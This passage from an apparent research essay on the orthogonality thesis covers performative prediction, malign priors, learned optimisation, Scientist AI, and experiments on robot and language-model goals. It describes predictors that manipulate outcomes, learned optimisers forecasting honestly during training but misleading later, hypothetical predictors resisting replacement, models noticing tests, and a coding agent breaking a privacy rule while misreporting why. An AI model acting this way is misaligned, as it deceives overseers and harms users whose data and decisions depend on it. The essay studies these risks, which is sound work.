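*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect the world, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the same distance as forecasting 37% and 13% for two outcomes whose true probabilities are 30% and 20%.

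For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes this error as small as desired. Such rules are impractical, however, because they make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a narrower model.

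### Removing the reward for influence

A more direct remedy is to score only forecasts that can't affect the outcome. The newspaper could choose one day in a hundred at random, lock that day's forecast in a drawer unread, and use only those days for scoring. The AI would always forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it would gain nothing from frightening savers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, similarly propose asking the AI what would happen if someone deleted its output immediately. The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong once savers have read it, because it describes a world in which they haven't.

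Oesterheld and colleagues suggest another approach, in which training treats the latest outcome probabilities as fixed, improves the forecast, and then repeats with new outcomes. In their bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. If each new forecast is set to the actual probability that resulted from the previous one, a predictor that starts at 50% drifts down towards 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up towards 90%. The second predictor would help cause bank runs, but only because of where it started. Its answers depend on their effects, so it isn't strictly goal-neutral, but nothing in its training favours a run over calm.

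A wrapper adds another difficulty, because it acts on only some forecasts. Suppose it picks whichever plan has the higher predicted chance of filling an order. Plan A's true chance is 60% and plan B's is 5%. If the predictor reports both figures accurately, the wrapper picks plan A and the expected log loss is 0.67. If the predictor reports 1% for plan A and 5% for plan B, the wrapper picks plan B and the expected loss is 0.20. Nobody discovers that the figure for plan A is false, because the wrapper never carries out plan A.

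Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes this conflict and proposes solving it with several predictors in zero-sum competition. If each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, neither gains by steering the wrapper toward a more predictable plan, because that raises both accuracies equally. A wrapper that sometimes picks a plan at random would also expose false predictions, though it would sometimes have to carry out a bad plan.

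People disagree about whether ordinary training would teach a predictor to exploit its influence. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explores the question in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* through an imaginary machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. John Maxwell (2019) replies in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* that the machine might model the Predict-O-Matic as an object with an excellent record, but not identify that object as itself. It would then have no special reason to consider the effects of its own answers. This is plausible for a machine trained on fixed records, but in the example of the towns, selection favoured the version that caused bank runs even though neither version had a model of itself.

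### When training finds an agent

A predictor could also acquire goals without being rewarded for influence. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how a training process that searches for a good model could find one that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. The learned goal may differ from the one used in training. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for having descendants, but people want many other things and invented contraception.

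A predictor can contain a search process without having goals in the outside world. A system that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves may need to search for strong moves, and it can do this without any preference about who wins. The problem arises if the inner search aims at some outcome in the world and picks forecasts that help bring it about. Such a system might forecast accurately throughout training because inaccurate forecasts would cause training to change it, and then give misleading forecasts later. Its training loss could be identical to an honest predictor's, so a developer could not tell from the loss alone which of the two they had.

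These inner goals are different from the goals of the agents a predictor describes. A predictor can forecast that a burglar will try the back window without wanting the burglar to get in. But if the burglar's goal also led the predictor to tell the homeowner, falsely, that the window was already locked, that goal would be controlling the predictor's behavior as well as explaining the burglar's.

The distinction is harder to maintain for a language model that continues text. When it predicts a burglar's next message, it produces a message that someone could send, and software that acts on the model's output may carry out the burglar's plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether training also leaves the model with stable preferences of its own.

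### Agents in the universal prior

Paul Christiano has argued that even an ideal predictor could come under the control of agents pursuing their own goals. His argument concerns the universal prior, which AIXI uses to give shorter programs more weight. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, he says that such agents would come to dominate the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in more detail.

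Some very short programs simulate whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit in a few lines but can produce very complicated patterns. Some simulated universes might contain intelligent beings, and some of those beings might work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make an easily located part of their universe display forecasts of the data those predictors will receive. A program that runs their universe and outputs the contents of that part is one of the hypotheses in the universal prior.

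These beings could forecast correctly for years, so the evidence would never count against their program. When a decision mattered to them, they could give a false forecast.

Their program needs enough weight to compete with the true explanation. Suppose the true explanation of a camera's pictures takes 1,000 bits, mostly to specify where the camera is in our universe. If the beings' program takes 950 bits, it starts with about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) times as much weight. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which program would be shorter. The beings can choose a convenient place to display their forecasts, and they can concentrate on predictors whose decisions matter. However, their program also has to single out the right camera, or they have to cover a great many cameras.

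Several objections concern the beings' abilities. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the author says the argument has never made sense to them. One objection in the surrounding discussion is that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program could only approximate the predictor they were trying to influence. They might still influence it if their approximation were good enough for a few important decisions.

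Another objection is that the predictor may be reasoning correctly. If the evidence suggests that we live in a simulation whose owners will interfere, a good predictor should predict that interference. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a partial change of mind about this objection, which its author once found convincing. Even if the predictor is reasoning correctly, its answers would then depend on what the simulation's owners want its users to do, which is a problem for anyone who planned to use it as a neutral component.

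The result may also not apply to machines that people can build because, as a comment on that essay points out, any real system could only approximate the universal prior. However, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* says that a more general argument can replace the part about this prior.

To show that a goal-neutral predictor is impossible, the argument would have to cover every suitable prior, because a builder can replace one prior with another, as with AIXI's bad priors. Taylor also uses sub-processes with their own aims to question whether goals and intelligence can be cleanly separated.

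### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent plan for avoiding these problems is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities isn't goal-directed, but one that artificially gives double weight to one category has a preference.

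They acknowledge that rewarding long-term accuracy could lead an AI to make the world more predictable. They therefore plan to train the system on fixed data, give it no memory between questions, and ask it about worlds where its answers have no influence.

They also expect simplicity to count against hidden agents. If a theory needs ten extra bits to describe an agent's secret instructions, its prior probability falls by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. The universal-prior argument challenges the first point, because its agents arise from simple laws and the program doesn't have to specify their goals. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* challenges the second, arguing that a hypothesis could reason abstractly about who might be controlling our observations, without simulating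 their universe, and that this reasoning could be both short and fast.

In their 2026 follow-up, Bengio and colleagues distinguish more explicitly between describing an agent and being one. They want the training data to record most text as something a particular person said. A threat in a novel would be recorded as a fact about the novel, and the predictor would have to explain why someone wrote it. Whether the threat is true would be a separate question. They specify what this conversion must achieve but do not yet give a complete algorithm for it.

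In the 2026 work, the wrapper also chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts. The predictor estimates what would happen if the newspaper announced 0.20 or 0.97. Separate code then picks one using written criteria that people can inspect, such as which forecast would do less harm, so the preference for a calm bank is in the wrapper.

Their formal condition, consequence-invariance, is a symmetry requirement. For example, a marker might move left or right along a numbered line, with the predictor's announcements influencing its direction. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, swapping them should swap them in the predictor's answers and change nothing else. A predictor that satisfies this condition can't push the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push towards −5 in the same way. It could still push the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0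 where it is. The condition therefore gives less protection where the world has few such symmetries.

Since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors, they impose the condition on the training process instead of on every predictor along the way. They then bound the probability of getting a dangerous predictor by

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and *C* limits how much training can multiply that share. If such a *C* exists, the inequality follows by simple algebra. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is difficult, and nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

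Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks the safety of a mental-health chatbot. It would cause widespread harm only if it made 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. But the errors of a learned optimiser would not be independent, since one mechanism could produce all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and argue that such mechanisms are still rare and that training has no direct signal leading to them. Hubinger's worry remains relevant because an inner planner might help with prediction, and training could favour it for that reason, whatever its goal.

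If the safety plan works, it also helps someone who wants to build a composite system. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and including the results in the next question. They warn that bad actors could do this, and that even asking for a plan could bring back the risks of goal-seeking. They want a second copy of the predictor to block harmful plans, supported by security measures and laws.

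*AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent supplies the goal and might propose an action such as installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences and supplies a warning. Someone who controls the code could remove the warning and keep the forecasts, so a successful Scientist AI would be the kind of predictor that the orthogonality argument needs.

### Predictors with goals nobody chose

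A failure of Scientist AI may not help the case against the orthogonality thesis. Suppose every attempt to train a highly capable predictor produces one with goals of its own. A builder could no longer trust it to forecast how many paperclips each plan will produce, so this version of the construction would fail. But the builder would now have a highly capable system whose goals nobody chose, which someone who thought intelligence brings good values would not have expected.

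For example, one predictor might try to keep markets quiet because quiet markets are easy to forecast. Another might serve beings in a simulated universe, and a third might care about some pattern in its training data. These systems would show that high intelligence can go with several odd, unplanned goals, but that alone would not establish weak orthogonality, which covers "almost any goal".

The failure counts against orthogonality only if these final goals converge no matter how people build the predictors. Agreement about means isn't enough, because two predictors with different final goals might both resist replacement, one to keep markets quiet and the other to help its simulated beings.

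The most obvious goal that predictors might share is a preference for predictable outcomes, but this preference arises when developers score forecasts against events the forecasts can influence, and developers can change how they score them. The preference also gives little reason to hope that intelligent systems will be kind, since harmful outcomes can be very predictable, as a bank's future is once it has collapsed.

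Another possibility, which Christiano raises in *Better priors as a safety problem*, is that the assumptions built into neural networks favor agents with certain simple goals. If so, hidden agents found by training might have similar goals. If every available method had the same bias, this would be evidence against the buildability claim, but the cause would be the method rather than intelligence itself.

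To use the claim that prediction brings goals of its own against weak orthogonality, a denier would have to show that every possible highly capable predictor has such goals, including predictors that no training process would find. They would also have to rule out agents that have other goals and don't use a separate predictor.

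## Experiments with learned world models and changed objectives

Researchers can test how much skill a system keeps when its goal changes by training a predictor, freezing it, and then changing only the objective. Robotics researchers run such experiments because they want machines that can take on new tasks without retraining. The results also bear on the orthogonality thesis, since some of these machines are close to a predictor in a wrapper.

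### A video predictor and a goal image

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their predictor in two stages. They first trained a network with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the network predict a numerical summary of the missing parts instead of the pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. They then froze this network and trained a smaller one to predict how the summary changes when a robot arm moves. The second network learned from less than 62 hours of recordings, which included failed attempts and had no labels for what the arm was supposed to be doing.

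The objective is a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in the gripper. At each step, a planner samples 800 possible movements and scores each one by how close its predicted result is to the photograph. It samples again around the best candidates, and after ten rounds the arm makes the movement that the search has settled on. The planner then starts again with a new camera image. In symbols, it looks for

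$$a^*=\arg\min_a \lVert P(a;z_{\text{now}})-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_1,$$

where *P* is the predictor and the two *z*'s are the summaries of the present scene and the photograph. This is the composite system's usual rule, with the objective equal to minus the distance from the goal.

The predictor never receives the photograph, so its forecast for a given movement is the same for every goal. It also learned from fixed recordings, so it could not be rewarded for influencing events. It is therefore nearly goal-neutral, though far less capable than an oracle.

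Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements, which they had trained further on the same collection of recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
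| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Grasping the box was the hardest task because the gripper had to open by the right amount. For picking up and placing, people supplied three photographs in order (object grasped, object near its destination, object in place), so they did some of the planning themselves. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. Because Octo is also a general model, the comparison doesn't measure how much performance the arm lost by not specialising.

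The goals were also limited to what a photograph can show, such as a cup on a shelf. This excludes goals like having as many cups as possible.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept goal images and a similar planner but varied the predictor's size from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Planning success rose predictably with training compute. In simulation, only predictors with at least 2 billion parameters could solve tasks that required interacting with objects. On Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals, changing the predictor's size corresponds to moving along the intelligence axis and changing the goal image to moving along the goal axis, but both cover only a small part of the graph.

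In a different set of simulated tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a success rate of 35.2% for a later version of V-JEPA 2, 58.3% after replacing its predictor, and 86.1% for a design that organises its predictions around objects. The usual distance score gave weak guidance when the arm was far from its goal, even when the researchers calculated it from real observations instead of forecasts. Some of the trouble was therefore in the objective, and better forecasts alone would not have fixed it.

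### Training first and choosing a reward later

The V-JEPA 2 planner takes about 16 seconds to choose each movement. Zero-shot reinforcement learning avoids this delay by doing most of the computation in advance. An agent trains without a reward function, receives one afterwards, and must act well on it without further training or planning.

The leading approach, the forward-backward method, predicts how much time an agent will spend in each state. Suppose a factory robot that turns left will spend six of the next ten minutes at the paperclip press and one at the tree nursery. If it turns right, it will spend one minute at the press and seven at the nursery. If the reward is one point per minute at the press, turning left is better, by 6 points to 1. Moving that reward to the nursery makes turning right better, by 7 points to 1, without changing the predictions.

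This example leaves out what the robot does after it turns, which should also depend on the reward. The forward-backward method therefore learns predictions for a whole family of policies, each with its own code *z*, which is a list of numbers. It works as follows:

1. Collect records of which states follow which actions, without any rewards.
2. Train a forward network *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) and a backward network *B*(*s*′). As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the first summarises where the agent will go if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy *z*, and the second summarises the possible routes to state *s*′. Multiplying the two summaries gives the expected visits to *s*′, relative to how common that state is in the data, with earlier visits counting for more.
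3. Train each policy *z* to choose the action with the highest value of *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)ᵀ*z*.
4. When someone supplies a reward *r*, multiply the reward of each sampled state by that state's backward summary, and average the results to get the code *z*ᵣ. Then run the policy with that code.

The method works because the quantity in step 3 is then the expected total reward:

$$F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[F(s,a,z_r)^\top B(s')\,r(s')\big].$$

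Negating the reward negates the code. The forward network then predicts where an agent with the opposite aim would go. This avoids the problem with the reversed chess engine's mid-game scores.

The forward network takes *z* as an input, but this doesn't by itself bias its forecasts, because *z* specifies which behaviour to forecast and different behaviours have different consequences. A more important difference from a bare predictor is that the policies are also learned in advance. *ABI* (2026) observes that most zero-shot methods train a policy network of this kind, and proposes a method without one.

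In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) gave the method its first broad test, on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. The tasks included reaching points in a maze, making a two-legged walker flip, and making a cheetah run forwards or backwards. For comparison, they trained a separate agent for each task on the same data plus that task's rewards. The forward-backward agent achieved 81% of the single-task agents' scores on average, and 85% on the most favourable of the three datasets.

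### Rewards that the features cannot express

Some rival methods in the 2022 tests failed in the maze despite describing each location accurately. A smaller example shows why. Suppose a corridor has positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the agent's only feature is its position, so it can only represent rewards that change at a constant rate along the corridor. If the only reward is at position 1, the closest fit rises to the right, so the agent walks past position 1 to position 2 and gets no reward. If the only reward is at position 0, the closest fit is flat, so the agent has no reason to move.

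*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) gives the general rule that an agent of this kind follows the best policy for the reward's projection onto its features, the closest reward those features can express. The same problem arises when the predictor's table has no column for an objective, except that the feature-based agent pursues a substitute goal instead of stopping.

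The forward-backward method learns its own features, but they have a similar limit. With a code of *d* numbers, its policies are exactly optimal only for a *d*-dimensional family of rewards. Touati and colleagues used codes of 100 numbers for the maze and 50 for the other environments. But good features can cover many goals. On a ring of 1,000 positions, an agent can learn to reach any position with just two features, a sine and a cosine.

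Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, extended the tests to 65 tasks, including some in which the agent had to work from images. Their guarantee of optimal policies also covers only rewards that the learned features can express. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that features learned just by predicting the next state can compete with those from more complicated methods, provided that training keeps the features from becoming nearly identical. This is encouraging for defenders of the wrapper construction, because learning these features doesn't require choosing a policy first.

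### A simulated human body with 45 rewards

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements of how much performance a model loses by being general, in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. They trained a forward-backward model to control a simulated human body, using a second network to encourage movements that resembled 29 hours of recorded human motion. They then tested the model on 45 reward functions and compared it with specialists, each trained from scratch on one of them. They also tested a planner that used the simulator itself to predict the results of its actions, so its forecasts were perfect.

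| Type of reward | Number | General model, % of specialist | Planner with perfect forecasts, % of specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89 | 82 |
| Moving upright | 8 | 87 | 102 |
| Poses on the ground | 6 | 71 | 88 |
| Moving with the body low | 4 | 67 | 100 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57 | 36 |
| Crawling | 8 | 48 | 54 |
| Rotating | 6 | 40 | 85 |
| Jumping | 1 | 38 | 74 |
| Handstand | 1 | 16 | 1 |

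The general model, with 25 million parameters, averaged 61% of the specialists' scores. A version with 288 million parameters averaged 72%. The smaller model reached target poses in 48% of attempts, compared with 98% for the specialists, and followed 83% of unfamiliar recorded motions, compared with 94%.

Results could differ sharply between similar objectives. The general model achieved 90% of a specialist's score for holding one face-down crawling position, but only 8% when it also had to crawl at a set speed. Tirinzoni and colleagues say the model struggles with tasks far from the recorded motions, including many movements on the ground.

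These failures aren't evidence against weak orthogonality. The handstand specialist scored 251 out of 300, so an agent could pursue that objective well. The difficulty was using one model for that objective and many others.

The scores may also exaggerate the loss. Fifty human evaluators judged that the general model and the specialists completed the reward tasks at similar rates. They found the general model more human-like in 83% of comparisons and the specialist more human-like in only 4%. Moving like a person lowered the general model's reward somewhat, and none of the 45 rewards measured it. The model had learned this tendency and kept it when the objective changed.

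The planner's results show how much performance depends on search. Even with perfect forecasts, its handstand score was only 1% of the specialist's. It looked 32 steps ahead, about one second, which may be too short to find a way into a handstand. It also needed at least 30 minutes to plan and carry out a ten-second episode, while the general model needed 12 seconds.

When the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned one-step predictor, the planner averaged 3% of the specialists' scores on nine standing and walking tasks. They think the planner chose action sequences unlike any in the data, where the predictor's errors built up. As with the parcel bins, a search for the highest predicted score tends to find options whose scores the predictor overestimates. V-JEPA 2 reduced this risk by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres.

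The system closest to a plain predictor in a wrapper did much worse here than the model that had learned its policies in advance. This supports the claim in *orthogonality is expensive* that engineers often have good reasons not to separate prediction from planning completely.

### Objectives that involve other objects

The simulated body could sense only itself, so researchers could not reward it for moving a box or making paperclips. *BFM-Zero* (2025) brought the forward-backward method to a real humanoid robot and added a quick search for a better code when the first one works poorly. *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) then added a box's position and its contact with the robot's hands to the information the model learns from. With this addition, one policy can carry, push or kick the box, depending on the reward it receives.

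The robot carried the box successfully in 94.3% of ordinary trials and 89.3% of trials in which it fell over, compared with 1.3% for a planning-based system. That system wasn't trained only to carry boxes, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using a general model. People divided each task into phases, such as grasping and lowering, and wrote a reward for each. The training data included recordings of carrying, pushing and kicking, so the results don't show that the model could serve an objective that needed unfamiliar movements.

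### Comparing the losses with the theory

According to the theoretical bounds, reward-free exploration multiplies the data needed by the number of states in the worst case. The experiments instead measure how much performance an agent loses with a given amount of data. In the 2022 tests, the general agent performed 19% worse on average than specialists that used the same data.

In the humanoid tests, the general model and each specialist trained for 30 million steps. The 45 specialists therefore used 1.35 billion steps in total, 45 times as many as the general model, which lost 39% on average. (It also had the motion recordings.)

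The theoretical multiplier can't be applied directly to the humanoid, because its body is described by 358 continuous measurements, so it has effectively infinitely many possible states. If its tasks had been as demanding as the worst case, no feasible amount of training would have been enough. But the worst case is a poor guide here, because researchers chose the rewards to represent recognisable activities, not to exploit errors in the data.

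The theory's worst-case penalty doesn't depend on the objective, but the humanoid's loss ranged from 11% for standing to 84% for the handstand. Limited data probably explains part of this difference. Limited capacity also explains some of the loss, since the larger model reduced the average from 39% to 28%. More data alone would not let a fixed-length code express every reward.

An average over 45 chosen rewards is weak evidence for a claim about "almost any goal". It is also weak evidence about high general intelligence, since predicting how a body balances is much easier than predicting how an engineer will respond to a changed password. Someone who believes that greater understanding would change an agent's goals can accept all of these results, because no system in the tests had a chance to reconsider its objective.

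## Experiments with language models given goals

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's messages. Software prompts the model for an action, carries it out, returns the result and repeats the process. This resembles a predictor in a wrapper, because a language model starts out as a predictor of text. But developers train the model further to be helpful and to refuse some requests, so it is no longer goal-neutral. Experiments can show whether a model trained this way still pursues whatever goal the prompt states.

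A model can fail at a goal it was given for several reasons. Suppose a developer tells a model to run a shop for profit, and the shop makes little money. The model may be bad at running shops. It may be good at it but give customers generous discounts because of an unintended tendency from its training. Or the developer may have deliberately trained it not to use profitable tricks such as lying about stock.

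Only the first explanation, a lack of ability, could count against weak orthogonality, and only if every agent that could have the goal lacked that ability. A model that could maximise profit but doesn't is an intelligent system with other dispositions, which the thesis allows. If deliberate training caused the failure, that is mild evidence for the buildability claim, since different training would probably have produced a different disposition.

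### Do models use their full ability?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They compared a model's score with the score it would get if it made full use of its skills:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of skills}-\text{random score}}.$$

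In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model's towers average 16.4 centimetres, but would average 17 if it measured as carefully as it can. It then gains 1.4 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it measures as well as it can.

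The models could measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% each time. For a 10-centimetre block, averaging 16 measurements cuts the typical error from 1 centimetre to a quarter of a centimetre. The models took many measurements when estimating a block's height was the whole task, but every model took fewer when it was the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

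Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not make it fully goal-directed. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, including one in which a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

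The models failed to use a skill they had, so lack of ability doesn't explain these results. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. The experiments tested only goals stated in the prompt, and every goal involved stacking blocks, so the results can't show whether effort depends on the goal.

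Researchers often can't tell from scores alone whether a model lacks a skill or has a different aim. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore also examined the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, while it moved through mazes. They decoded some of the model's planned moves from this activity, as well as a rough map that included its position and the target's. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, so when it took a wrong turn, it may have been heading for the right target with an inaccurate map.

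In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to unlock a door, and it succeeded in every attempt. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached its target in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. Keys usually matter in stories and games, so training on such text may have left the model with a habit of collecting them, which interferes only weakly with the stated goal.

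### Keeping a goal under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to adopt it. Each group of shares served only one of the goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that serve its original goal without these messages and 60% with them, its drift score is 0.2.

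When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to make a profit. With the profit goal, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9 and the two weaker models scored between 0.5 and 0.6, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the drift. Drift fell sharply in every model when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's only one. The models may have had a stronger tendency to cut emissions than to seek profit, but Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the messages about emissions were more persuasive.

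In a harder test, the researchers told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions, and then to switch back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. One likely cause is that models imitate their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced an agent's past actions with random strings, the models drifted more as the amount of random text grew, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Such drift would be a failure of ability, since the agent can't break a pattern when it needs to.

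Newer models did much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with a more explicit prompt, and every model except the old GPT-4o mini stayed with the profit goal for all 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. Some were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Other models identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. In the test that required switching goals, for example, several put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the investment tests.

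Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal in the system prompt halfway through a simulation. A composite system would act on the new goal at its next decision. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length before acting, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The goal guiding some models' behaviour therefore comes partly from the record of their earlier actions, and a builder can't change it just by editing the system prompt.

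When instructions conflict, models differ in which one they treat as the goal. When the system prompt asked for profit and the user's next message asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. Both models could pursue either goal, and which instruction they put first probably depends on how their developers trained them.

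The most relevant test for the orthogonality thesis took place in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told the models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the hospital administration sent messages urging the models to treat the sickest first. Most of the recent models still sorted patients by insurance, so they competently pursued a goal that many people would find repugnant. In some transcripts from the project, however, the models remarked that they were probably being tested, so they might act differently with real patients.

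### Goals that conflict with a model's training

Experiments with coding agents give clearer evidence that models serve some goals less faithfully than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a rule and then asked them to write 12 pieces of software, one after another. Each rule favoured one side of a conflict between usefulness and privacy, convenience and security, or efficiency and security. The existing code sometimes contained comments in favour of the other side.

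GPT-5 mini almost never broke a rule that protected privacy. When the rule put usefulness first and the comments argued for privacy, it broke the rule nearly every time, though it had followed the same rule without the comments. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, its violation rate rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved towards privacy and security in two of the three conflicts. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy. Under pressure, it broke a rule requiring it to anonymise user records, and told the user it was doing so to preserve the data.

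GPT-5 mini followed the rule that put usefulness first until the comments appeared, so it was able to serve that goal. (It also broke the rule favouring convenience more and more often without any comments, but those violations may have been mistakes.) The difference between models also suggests that the direction of drift depends on training, because intelligence alone doesn't explain why one model moved towards privacy and another away from it. Saebo and colleagues similarly suggest that Grok Code Fast 1 may have had weaker safety training. They tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, and designed the rules to force a choice between two options.

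Role-play covers a wider range of characters. According to the prediction orthogonality thesis, a good enough predictor could simulate a brilliant villain without sharing the villain's aims. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well finished chatbots do this. They gave 18 model versions descriptions of 800 characters from fiction, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another language model looked for lines that were out of character and rated each from 1 to 5 for severity. The score was

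$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T,$$

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *D*ₘ is the highest of them, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A character with two lapses, rated 3 and 2, who speaks six times scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 3.1.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so it comes with selfishness rather than outright malice. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which the queen openly insulted the king and he threatened her. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, which fit the characters much better.

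Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. That is plausible, and it fits GLM-4.6 ranking first for villains but only tenth in general conversation. But they compare only finished chatbots, not the same models before safety training, so they can't isolate the cause. Some of their figures also suggest another explanation, that scenes with villains may be harder to write. Among villains, the average penalty was higher for characters described as loyal (3.74) than for those described as cruel (3.33), and safety training gives models no reason to avoid loyalty.

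Even if safety training caused the whole gap, the result would show only that developers can make a model worse at portraying certain goals. It would count against weak orthogonality only if no training could produce a model that portrays them well. Writing dialogue for a schemer is also different from carrying out a scheme, so the scores are weak evidence about agents, whatever caused the gap.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

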